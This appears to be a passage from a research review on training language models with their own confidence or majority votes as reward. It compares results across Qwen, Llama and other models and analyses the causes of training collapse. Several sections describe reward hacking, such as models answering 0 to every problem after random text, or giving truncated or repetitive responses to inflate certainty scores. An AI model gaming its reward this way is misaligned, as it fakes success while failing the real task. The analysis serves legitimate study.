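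The graph puzzles show that a model's strength in one subject doesn't fully transfer to others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with gold rewards on eight graph puzzles, reached 99% of its highest training reward after 150 updates. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates on eight mathematics problems and 268 on eight science problems. Rahman and colleagues interpret a fast rise in the reward as a sign that the model is memorizing answers, because settings with a fast rise also tended to show smaller gains in test accuracy and more harm from corrupted labels. The comparison across subjects mixes two model sizes, since the smaller models never solved the graph puzzles.

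Earlier experiments by Song and colleagues found almost no generation–verification gap on questions that depend on knowing a single fact. Agreement between repeated attempts at a mathematics problem is informative because incorrect attempts can reach different answers while correct ones reach the same answer. Repeated attempts to recall a fact the model never learned have no such tendency to converge on the correct answer.

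### Base models and tuned models

Models trained on the same problems with the same reward can have very different results. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on MATH with self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Base models (those with pretraining only) improved for about 20 updates and then declined, some to below where they began. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math, which kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

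The early gain was smaller than it looked. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, *No Free Lunch* separates right answers from right answers in the required format:

| Updates | Right answer and right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A program that checks only properly formatted answers would have recorded an improvement of 28 problems by update 20, although the number of right answers fell by two, from 291 to 289. By update 40 that number had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give this last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in their table.) Training with the confidence reward had mainly made the model finish its responses properly, and a format reward could have done the same.

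Zhang and colleagues explain which models gain by their initial entropy. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture with self-certainty:

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 5% | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 10% | 0.709 | Clear gain |
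| 15% | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 20% | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 100% | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

Entropy separates the two groups. But a fall from 0.709 to 0.489 didn't remove the gain, while a further fall to 0.436 did, so either the threshold is sharp or something else also changed. Mixing in the instruction-tuned model also makes the base model better at following the required format, which would leave less room for the easiest kind of improvement.

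They also offer an explanation for the later decline. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often occur at points of high entropy, where the reasoning could take another direction, and a reward for certainty suppresses them. Over 80 updates with self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B's responses and from 0.053 to 0.044 in Qwen3-4B's. On this view, a model that hesitates often first improves by hesitating less, then gets worse because it stops reconsidering its mistakes. The frequencies fit this explanation but don't establish that the missing words caused the errors. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B used these words a seventh as often as the Qwen3 models, yet it improved and then declined in the same way.

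He and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and can't predict whether sharpening will help. They trained four models on DAPO with majority voting: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, and a relative of each fine-tuned on worked examples. For the Qwen relative, those examples were long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The share of rewards that matched the gold reward stayed above 80% for the fine-tuned Qwen model but fell almost to zero by update 200 for the base Qwen model. The base Llama model failed by update 40, and its fine-tuned relative improved at first but later collapsed. In both families, the base model began with more entropy and did worse than its fine-tuned relative.

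*No Free Lunch* compares how much accuracy rises early in training, whereas He and colleagues compare how long the reward stays accurate. A model with high entropy spreads its responses over many answers, so it has more room to change. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which answer the model concentrates on. In the formula for majority voting, $p_m(M-p^*)$, the sign comes from $M$, which is 1 if the majority is right and 0 if it is wrong. Entropy is related to $p_m$ and $p^*$ but contains no information about $M$. High entropy would therefore help a model improve quickly if its majorities are mostly right, but not if they are mostly wrong. Zhang and colleagues themselves use a factor besides entropy, stronger knowledge of the subject, to explain Qwen2.5-Math's steady gains.

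He and colleagues' measure also has a weakness. When the majority answer is wrong, a response that gives a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0. If 20% of responses give the majority answer and 5% give the correct one, 75% of the rewards match the gold reward even though the pseudo-label is wrong. High agreement can therefore mean that the majority answers are right or only that the responses are scattered. Agreement near zero does show that the majority is wrong on nearly every problem, because all the rewards for a problem match when its majority answer is right.

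The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. DeepSeek built its 1.5B model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so DeepSeek's model differs from the base model in mathematical pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In a wider comparison of 11 models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was stable without any fine-tuning, while the general instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached complete agreement among its rollouts by update 180, as the base model did. Every Llama model eventually collapsed, the base model first and the instruction-tuned one last. Whether a model has been tuned is thus a poor predictor of stability by itself, and what it learned in tuning seems to matter more.

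Model size also has mixed effects. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B, and that a 3B Llama-based model stayed stable for about 40 updates longer than its 8B version. They suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster. But in *Co-rewarding*, self-certainty training on MATH raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MATH500 score by 7.8 points, and the scores of the 1.7B and 4B models by only 1.2 and 0.4. A larger model's confidence may be more accurate, but the model may also exploit an inaccurate reward sooner.

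### Changing the model instead of the reward

Comparing model families can't show what causes the difference, because Qwen and Llama differ in their data, training and much else. Rahman and colleagues looked for the cause by altering a Llama model before reinforcement learning.

Lack of exploration does not explain Llama's failure, since it should have made Llama's responses less varied than Qwen's. When trained on eight mathematics problems with gold rewards, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its highest training reward after 55 updates, compared with 170 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet its responses remained more diverse than Qwen's afterwards. This is further evidence against the idea that high initial entropy makes a model suitable.

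Next they had another language model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer, a property they call faithfulness. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them. Llama's advantage in diversity disappeared when they counted only faithful responses.

Faithfulness plausibly matters for confidence too. Agreement among 16 responses is good evidence if they reached the answer by partly separate routes. If the model has in effect settled on an answer before writing varied reasoning around it, the 16 responses are closer to one response repeated. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure whether faithful models have more accurate majority answers, so this link is a conjecture.

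Their intervention had two parts. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and they fine-tuned on 43,500 mathematics problems with either complete reasoning traces or final solutions alone. Then they trained the resulting models with majority voting:

- With continued pretraining and reasoning traces, accuracy rose the most, on mathematics and on science problems outside the training subject.
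- With reasoning traces alone, it rose modestly.
- With final solutions instead of traces, majority voting produced no substantial gain, even after the same continued pretraining.
- The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

The reasoning traces also raised faithfulness. A Llama model can therefore learn from majority voting after suitable preparation, so the model family is a proxy for what the model has already learned. But the preparation requires worked solutions for tens of thousands of problems, so some of the labeling that the confidence reward avoids is still needed at an earlier stage.

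### Gains that a random reward also produces

Much of the evidence for confidence rewards comes from Qwen models, and some of these improve with rewards that contain no information at all. Shao, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a series of increasingly uninformative rewards. On MATH500, accuracy rose by:

| Reward in training | Gain in percentage points |
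|---|---|
| Gold | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Nearly all the rewards here, including majority voting, come close to gold rewards. Majority voting added 5.7 more points than random rewards did, and gold rewards added 7.7 more than random. The same rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

A random reward has zero covariance with correctness, so the covariance condition predicts no average change. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to the clipping in GRPO, which tends to favour behaviour that is already common in the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run it, and this habit correlates with correct answers. The model did this in 65% of responses before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with uninformative rewards.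 If this explanation is right, a random reward also sharpens the model, but without measuring its confidence. Subtracting the random-reward gain then leaves only the gain from the information in the vote.

The finding also weakens the evidence from corrupted labels. Qwen can learn mathematics with 70% of its labels wrong, but this could be either because the errors are scattered, as in the calculation above, or because Qwen improves with almost any reward.

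A second explanation is that the test problems were in the models' training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question. It reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

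Contamination of this kind distorts the evidence for premise 1. A model that remembers a problem's correct answer gives it in most of its responses, so confidence and correctness rise together. We can't infer much from either about problems the model hasn't seen. If the pretraining text also included the training problems, the pseudo-labels would be more accurate than on new problems.

Low starting scores inflate some results further. In *Co-rewarding*, Qwen3-8B-Base rises from 27.8% to 89.8% on GSM8K after training with majority voting. But the untrained model scores 72.4% on the much harder MATH500, so its low GSM8K score can hardly reflect its arithmetic ability. For Qwen2.5-3B, *Co-rewarding* reports a starting accuracy of 19.5% on GSM8K, whereas Zhao and colleagues, in the first paper on self-certainty, measured 67.3%. After training with majority voting on MATH, the model's GSM8K scores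 are nearly the same in the two papers, at 82.4% and 82.0%. The reported gains are therefore 63 and 15 points, and nearly all of the difference comes from how the two groups tested the untrained model.

Several gains are harder to explain away. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that an entropy reward beat random and format rewards by about 5 or 6 points on MATH500 and AMC. That margin is much smaller than the headline figures, but the controls used the same model and the same tests. The altered Llama models are another example. Continued pretraining on web text could have exposed them to benchmark problems, but the version fine-tuned on final solutions had been pretrained on the same text, and majority voting hardly helped it.

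Results from the unaltered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are the most direct evidence, because the model already follows instructions and belongs to a family that random rewards seldom improve. In *Co-rewarding*, training on MATH with majority-vote rewards raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 46.8% on MATH500, from 65.7% to 78.8% on GSM8K and from 10.5% to 20.5% on AMC. Gold rewards gave 47.0%, 77.9% and 22.1%. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 57.3% to 48.0% with majority voting and fell just as far with gold rewards.

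These figures contradict the claim in *No Free Lunch* that instruction-tuned models have little to gain. They also appear to conflict with Rahman and colleagues, who saw no improvement from majority voting in the same Llama model. The most likely reason is the choice of training problems. MATH includes many problems that Llama already solves reliably, and Rahman and colleagues removed all of those. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the harder DAPO-14k instead of MATH, its gain on MATH500 dropped from 7.6 points to 3.6, while the gain from gold rewards grew.

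## What happens when the correlation fails: reward hacking and amplified error

A model's confident answers can be mostly correct before training and mostly wrong after it. The third premise is that this doesn't happen: the correlation survives as the policy changes. In terms of the covariance condition, accuracy on the training problems is still rising at update $k$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_k}(r_k, c \mid x)\big] > 0,$$

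where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $r_k$ is the current reward. A gold reward is the same function at every update, so only the policy changes. A confidence reward changes as well, because the same parameters determine both the responses and their scores.

The correlation can fail in two ways. In amplified error, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer it already preferred. In reward hacking, it finds outputs that score as confident regardless of the problem. Suppose a model starts with a correct majority answer on 640 of 1,000 problems. Amplified error alone would leave it with 360 wrong answers that differ from problem to problem. If it instead hacks the reward by answering 0 every time, it might get ten problems right. In both cases, all the rollouts for each problem agree, so the average majority-vote reward is 1.

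Researchers therefore can't tell the two failures apart from the reward, but they often can by checking accuracy and reading the answers. Amplified error by itself leaves accuracy close to that of the initial vote, so a drop far below that level needs another explanation. The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the model gives the same answer to unrelated problems.

### A formal definition

So far, this report has used "reward hacking" to mean that the reward rises while performance on the real task falls. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it more strictly, by comparison with a base policy. Here, the base policy is the model before training on its own confidence. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward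 than the base policy.

The first condition excludes rewards that were never related to the task. The second requires accuracy to fall below its starting value. A model whose accuracy goes from 40% to 60% and back to 50% has declined since its peak, but it is not reward hacking by this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when everyone drives normally. When the researchers optimized the self-driving cars for average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the original correlation gave almost no information about what would happen if they did.

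They also prove a lower bound on the true reward. With correctness as the true reward, let $\Delta r$ be the rise in average reward since the start of training, $\Delta c$ the rise in accuracy, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviations of reward and correctness under the base policy $\pi_0$, and $\kappa$ their correlation under that policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta c}{\sigma_c} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - 1\right].$$

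The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved, which is largest when responses that used to be rare become common. The bound takes the gain in reward and subtracts a penalty, which is larger when the policy has moved farther or the correlation is weaker. If the result is positive, accuracy must have risen.

For example, suppose the majority answer has a share of 0.6 on every problem. It is correct on 80% of them, and on the rest the correct answer has a share of 0.1. Accuracy starts at 50%, and the correlation between reward and correctness is 0.73. If training makes every majority answer certain, $\chi^2$ is 0.67 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 18 percentage points, while the actual gain is 30.

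The theorem requires a positive correlation and a policy that produces only responses the base policy could also produce. Ordinary sampling gives every response some probability, so language models meet the second requirement, though $\chi^2$ can be very large. The correlation is computed over all prompts and responses together, so it can be positive even when confidence is no use for ranking two responses to the same problem. In that case the theorem still holds but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

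The theorem also assumes that the reward function is fixed, which matters most for confidence rewards. If the pseudo-labels are the majority answers from before training, a policy that answers 0 to every question earns almost no reward, so training does not push the model towards it. If training recomputes the majority answers at each update, the same policy earns the maximum reward. The theorem does not cover this second case, because the reward for a response changes as the model's other responses change.

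A KL penalty may do little to stop this. Suppose the original model gave the answer 0 once in a thousand attempts and the trained model always gives it. The KL divergence between their answers is only 6.9. With a penalty weight of 0.001, that subtracts 0.007 from the reward, while the majority-vote reward in the example rises by 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead, because it is much larger in cases like this one, where it is 999.

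In their own experiment with a language model, either a KL or a chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking. They optimized the model for the score of a small reward model and used the score of a larger one as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty. These results use the best weight for each penalty, which would be hard to find without access to the true reward.

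### One answer to every problem

Shafayat and colleagues report the clearest case of reward hacking with a majority-vote reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, with 32 rollouts per problem and a KL weight of 0.001. Average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 updates. It then fell steeply, while a model trained with gold rewards kept improving.

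As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both suddenly jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found almost random text followed by the same final answer, in the same template, for nearly every problem.

Amplified error doesn't explain this, because it would have made each problem's existing majority answer more common rather than giving unrelated problems the same answer. The jump in KL divergence also indicates that the model was producing text the original would hardly ever have written. A constant answer solves almost no problems, so the run also meets the stricter definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The random text is possible because the vote scores only the final answer, so the reward doesn't favour sensible reasoning before it.

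Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one identical response to every prompt is an optimal policy under the majority-vote reward. But any policy that always gives the same answer to the same problem is equally optimal, including one that is always right, so optimality alone doesn't explain why training collapses to a constant answer. They suggest that this happens when giving a constant answer is easier to learn than solving the problems.

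A majority vote does penalize a new answer at first. If 30% of the responses to a problem are correct and the rest are scattered, responses that answer 0 have a negative advantage as long as they make up less than 30% of the total. Once 0 becomes the most common answer, the correct responses have a negative advantage instead. On hard problems, no answer has a large share, so a new answer needs fewer responses to become the most common. This fits the earlier decline on the harder training set.

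A model's reasoning can also remain correct after its final answers collapse. Rahman and colleagues give two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates of majority-vote training on science problems. One problem asks how to prepare a sucrose solution with a given concentration from 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculates that this requires 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed, with constant $k$. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, then again answers 0. Both responses receive a reward of 1 because all the rollouts agree.

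In these two cases, the model could still solve the problem but had stopped reporting the solution. A benchmark that checks only final answers would count both as failures, so near-zero accuracy does not prove that the model has lost the ability. Two selected examples can't show how often this happens, and the random text in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run suggests that some collapses damage the reasoning too.

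### Three patterns of failure

He et al. looked for the same rise and fall with other rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. With the majority-vote reward, the model at first matched or exceeded one trained with gold rewards. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

They also tracked the share of majority-vote rewards that agreed with the gold reward, and this share fell too. The fall is ambiguous by itself, because amplified error can lower the share without changing any majority answer. When responses are scattered, many rewards are right even if the majority answer is wrong, and that becomes less true as the responses converge on the wrong answer. The loss of accuracy on the benchmarks is better evidence that something more had gone wrong.

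Next they compared five rewards, each with its own tuned settings, over one pass through the data:

| Reward | How training failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline | The vote scores only the final answer, so the wording cannot raise it |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline | Comparison with the uniform distribution is a less aggressive way of sharpening |
| Raw probability | Responses became very short | Every additional token lowers the product |
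| Token entropy | Responses became repetitive | Predictable tokens raise the average |
| Average log-probability | Responses became repetitive | Predictable tokens raise the average |

The last three failures follow from the formulas' biases towards short or padded responses. Self-certainty also averages over tokens, so its slower decline is harder to explain. The table gives the interpretation that He and colleagues propose, but they did not test it separately.

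To find out whether better settings would prevent the decline, they varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Mini-batch size and number of rollouts greatly affected when the decline began, but performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings. They then combined the most stable choices in one long run, which collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

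### Certainty rewards on programming problems

He and colleagues expect that dividing by length would reduce raw probability's bias towards short responses. In a later study of programming, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that responses can shrink drastically even under rewards that average over tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, on 6,753 competitive programming problems. They used four certainty-based rewards, each averaged over the whole response: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the top-two gap. For comparison, they trained the same model using GRPO with gold rewards from test cases. They left out majority voting because programs are hard to compare.

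Each update used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each. There was no KL penalty, and responses could have at most 8,192 tokens. The models changed as follows:

| Measure | Early in training | Gold rewards, update 100 | Certainty rewards, update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Entropy over the response | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
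| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

Rewarding average confidence does not directly penalize long responses, but a model can raise the average by leaving out the passages where it is unsure. On a hard problem, those passages are often the reasoning. Some shortening was probably useful at first. Responses averaged 7,300 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many must have reached the limit, and the model trained with gold rewards also became more concise.

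Some runs ended with long responses instead of short ones. By updates 150 to 170, the default runs using token entropy, average log-probability and the top-two gap were producing responses of around 8,000 tokens or more with almost no entropy. This fits the figures for update 100 if the responses first shrank and then filled up with predictable text. Short responses and long, predictable ones both raise the average certainty, so the formula alone does not determine which a run will end with.

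On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, the model trained with gold rewards reached 15.4% after 100 updates. Token entropy reached 16.6% after 30 updates and average log-probability 15.1% after 50, but both later declined to 13.9%. Self-certainty peaked at 15.2% and fell to 9.3% by update 200. Token entropy's early lead is weak evidence of an advantage, because it amounts to about three of the benchmark's 279 problems and compares the best result from its run with the gold-reward run's result at a fixed point. When Jin and colleagues allowed responses of 16,000 tokens in testing, gold rewards led 17.9% to 14.7% after 80 updates.

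The decline extended to mathematics, which was not part of the training. With the top-two gap as the reward, the model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (76.7%) at least once in 32 attempts at update 80, but only 18 (60.0%) at update 105. It had lost correct answers that it could previously reach.

#### Whether certainty still identified correct programs

Jin and colleagues tested the correlation directly by sampling eight responses to each LiveCodeBench problem at update 105. In the models trained on certainty, correct and incorrect programs both had higher scores, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than in the model trained with gold rewards.

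The overlap in certainty between correct and incorrect programs matters more than the rise in certainty, since a uniform rise would not change GRPO's advantages. The rank-biserial correlation, which equals $2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$, measures this overlap. It is 0 when certainty does not separate correct programs from incorrect ones and 1 when it separates them perfectly. The correlation was weaker after certainty training for all four scores.

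The correlation appears to be pooled across problems, since the description of the test includes no comparison within each problem. It may therefore reflect differences between easy and hard problems, so it is only indirect evidence about the third premise. The test also compares models trained in different ways, but the premise is about one model before and after training. Comparing only programs for the same problem, at several points in one training run, would show whether correct programs still received higher rewards than incorrect ones.

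#### Returning to gold rewards

Jin and colleagues also took models from different stages of certainty training and trained them with gold rewards for 40 more updates. If the switch worked, developers could start without test cases and add them later. The table gives the resulting accuracies on LiveCodeBench. Training with gold rewards from the beginning gave 15.4%.

| Reward in the first stage | Gold rewards from update 50 | Gold rewards from update 105 |
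|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% |
| Top-two gap | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |

They conclude that a model can recover from an early stage of certainty training but not from a late one. This holds for self-certainty, where starting from update 80 also gave only 12.5%, and for average log-probability. But the other two models nearly caught up when starting from update 105, and their accuracy was still rising. These recoveries, like the responses that reason correctly and then answer 0, suggest that collapse can suppress an ability without erasing it.

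They attribute the failures to low entropy, since GRPO has nothing to compare when a model's rollouts are all alike. But something else must explain the difference in recovery, because entropy at update 105 was about 0.14 for self-certainty, which did not recover, and about 0.13 for the top-two gap and token entropy, which mostly did.

#### Stronger optimization and larger models

Changing the number of rollouts or the temperature altered the speed and form of the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 slowed it in some runs. A more effective optimizer does more damage when the reward is wrong, even though it helps when the reward is correct. Making three rounds of updates on each batch instead of one, and changing the clipping limit, raised the peak accuracy with gold rewards to 17.8%. With token entropy as the reward, three rounds lowered final accuracy from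 13.9% to 8.3%.

Results on larger models were mixed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct reached 22.1% on LiveCodeBench with gold rewards and at most 17.1% with certainty rewards. Qwen3-4B, however, reached 41.5% with self-certainty and 34.6% with gold rewards, and self-certainty kept its lead through update 105. On version 6 of the benchmark, the two rewards produced almost equal scores, 26.3% and 26.5%.

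The Qwen3-4B result is the study's strongest evidence against a general collapse, but Jin and colleagues ran a control with random rewards only on the other two models. The 1.5B model, now trained with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards and 14.5% with the best certainty reward. On the 7B model, random and certainty rewards performed about equally well. Without the same control on Qwen3-4B, it is unclear how much of its gain came from the information in self-certainty.

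### Is collapse inevitable?

Experiments by He et al. and Jin et al. indicate that small models trained for a long time on large, varied sets of problems usually collapse, and that tuning usually delays this instead of preventing it. He et al. conclude that all confidence rewards eventually fail, whatever the settings, and Jin et al. write that certainty-based methods "inevitably collapse". The experiments don't establish these broader claims, and neither does the theory of single problems, which predicts a plateau.

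Several runs did not collapse during the observed training. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs on 32 or 128 problems lasted 600 updates without collapsing, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Majority voting also remained stable on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and with the model from the code study.

A training run that is stable for a limited time may still collapse later, but majority voting can remain stable because it stops changing the model once all the rollouts agree. Shafayat and colleagues give this explanation for a run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where the reward quickly approached its maximum and accuracy held steady. With a large training set, the rollouts still disagree on some problems, so training can continue to change the model.

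Certainty-based rewards have no such stopping point, which may be why a fairly small training set did not prevent accuracy from falling in the code study. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, responses took longer to shrink, but accuracy with self-certainty as the reward still fell from 16% to 10%.

Zhao and colleagues were more optimistic about Intuitor, arguing that computing self-certainty from the current policy guards against exploitation because the scorer changes with the model. In their experiments, a policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer, but training remained stable when the current policy was the scorer.

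Longer and more varied tests contradict the general claim. Rahman and colleagues computed self-certainty from the current policy and saw a collapse in every setting they tried. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 updates. One pass through the 7,500 problems that Zhao and colleagues used takes about 59 updates at their batch size, so stability over a pass or two is not strong evidence that longer runs would be stable. In the default runs of the code study, self-certainty gave the 1.5B model the lowest final accuracy of the four rewards. Two of the Intuitor researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, also worked on that study.

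When Shafayat and colleagues kept the original model's majority answers fixed as pseudo-labels, training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' apparently opposite result about freezing, because they froze the scorer rather than the answers. A fixed pseudo-label rewards one particular answer to each problem, so a policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns almost nothing. A frozen scorer assigns a score to any text, including text unlike anything the original model would write, so the policy can search for whatever scores highest. Using the current policy as the scorer removes that fixed target, but it also lets the policy raise its score by becoming more certain of whatever it writes.

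## Why wrong answers cancel across problems or spread

The fourth premise is that what a model learns on one problem doesn't make its answers to others worse. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one can raise or lower accuracy on the rest. Experiments have found both effects.

### Gains after training on wrong answers

In a transfer test, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. Training on any one of six problems corrected the model's greedy answers to two unseen problems, even though the highest-reward rollouts on the training problems stayed mostly wrong.

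Those are the same two problems whose greedy answers became correct when He and colleagues trained on them directly, and the highest-reward responses to them were usually right. So the six training problems could help by making the model favour its high-probability responses in general, without teaching it any mathematics. The test included no problem on which those responses were wrong. On such a problem, the same transfer would probably have done harm.

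He and colleagues also trained with majority voting on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The run did not collapse, and the model's reasoning still improved. Under the covariance condition, accuracy on problems with a wrong majority should fall at first, so any improvement on other problems must come through the shared parameters. That improvement may not mean the model got better at mathematics, since even random rewards improve some models.

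### Other problems outweigh a problem's own label

In an October 2026 preprint, Wilson and colleagues offer the explanation that a wrong label is only one of many influences on the model's next answer to the same problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In a large batch, the other problems together therefore affect that output far more than the problem's own gradient does.

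With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that problem for two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share was 0.83% with 64 problems. A step ten times smaller reduced the measured change about a hundredfold, so the measure grows with the square of the step size. On a scale proportional to step size, the shares would be roughly 3% to 9%, which is still small.

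The share depends heavily on batch size. It was 30% on the Llama model with only eight problems in the batch. The theory of single problems is therefore a reasonable guide when a model trains on one or very few problems at a time, but a poor one for ordinary batches.

In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the analyzed problems. A small enough step along the majority-vote update would still have raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. The other problems in the batch contributed almost exactly as much to this improvement as they would have with gold rewards.

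### Shrinkage and misdirection

The majority-vote update differs from the gold update only because of problems with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $s$ is the shrinkage. If $s = 0.2$, the model moves 80% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold rewards, which is like using a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which moves the model in a direction the gold update would not.

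Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors from different problems add up. Take $n$ vectors with root-mean-square length $\ell$, and let $\rho$ be their average pairwise alignment, which is zero when they share no direction and one when they are identical. Their sum has squared length

$$n\,\ell^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

For 10,000 vectors of length 1, the sum has length 100 if $\rho = 0$ and about 1,418 if $\rho = 0.02$. With enough vectors, even a slight alignment accounts for most of the sum's length.

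Now suppose a batch has $B$ problems and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have wrong majorities. Let $\ell_e$ and $\rho_e$ describe the perpendicular errors from those problems, and $\ell_g$ and $\rho_g$ the gold gradients from all the problems. Applying the formula to both sums gives Proposition 2 of Wilson and colleagues:

$$\frac{\|E_\perp\|^2}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|^2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\ell_e^2}{\ell_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}.$$

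Error coherence, $\rho_e$, measures how much wrong pseudo-labels on different problems push the parameters in the same direction. If $\rho_e$ is zero, the total error grows with the square root of the batch size, while the gold signal eventually grows in proportion to the batch size, so misdirection approaches zero. If $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection approaches $\varepsilon(\ell_e/\ell_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ rather than zero as the batch grows.

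The table gives the length of the misdirection relative to the gold update for a batch in which 40% of the majorities are wrong. Errors and gold gradients are assumed to have the same length, and $\rho_g$ is set to 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Problems in the batch | Errors share no direction | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
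| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

This is only the algebra of adding vectors. Whether the errors of a real majority vote share a direction has to be measured.

### Comparing the updates on five models

To measure it, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

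The natural comparison is the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way. But even two gold updates computed from different problems are far from parallel, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into two halves and computed three cosines between the halves: $X$ between majority vote and gold, $Y$ between gold and gold, and $Z$ between majority vote and majority vote. The ratio

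$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

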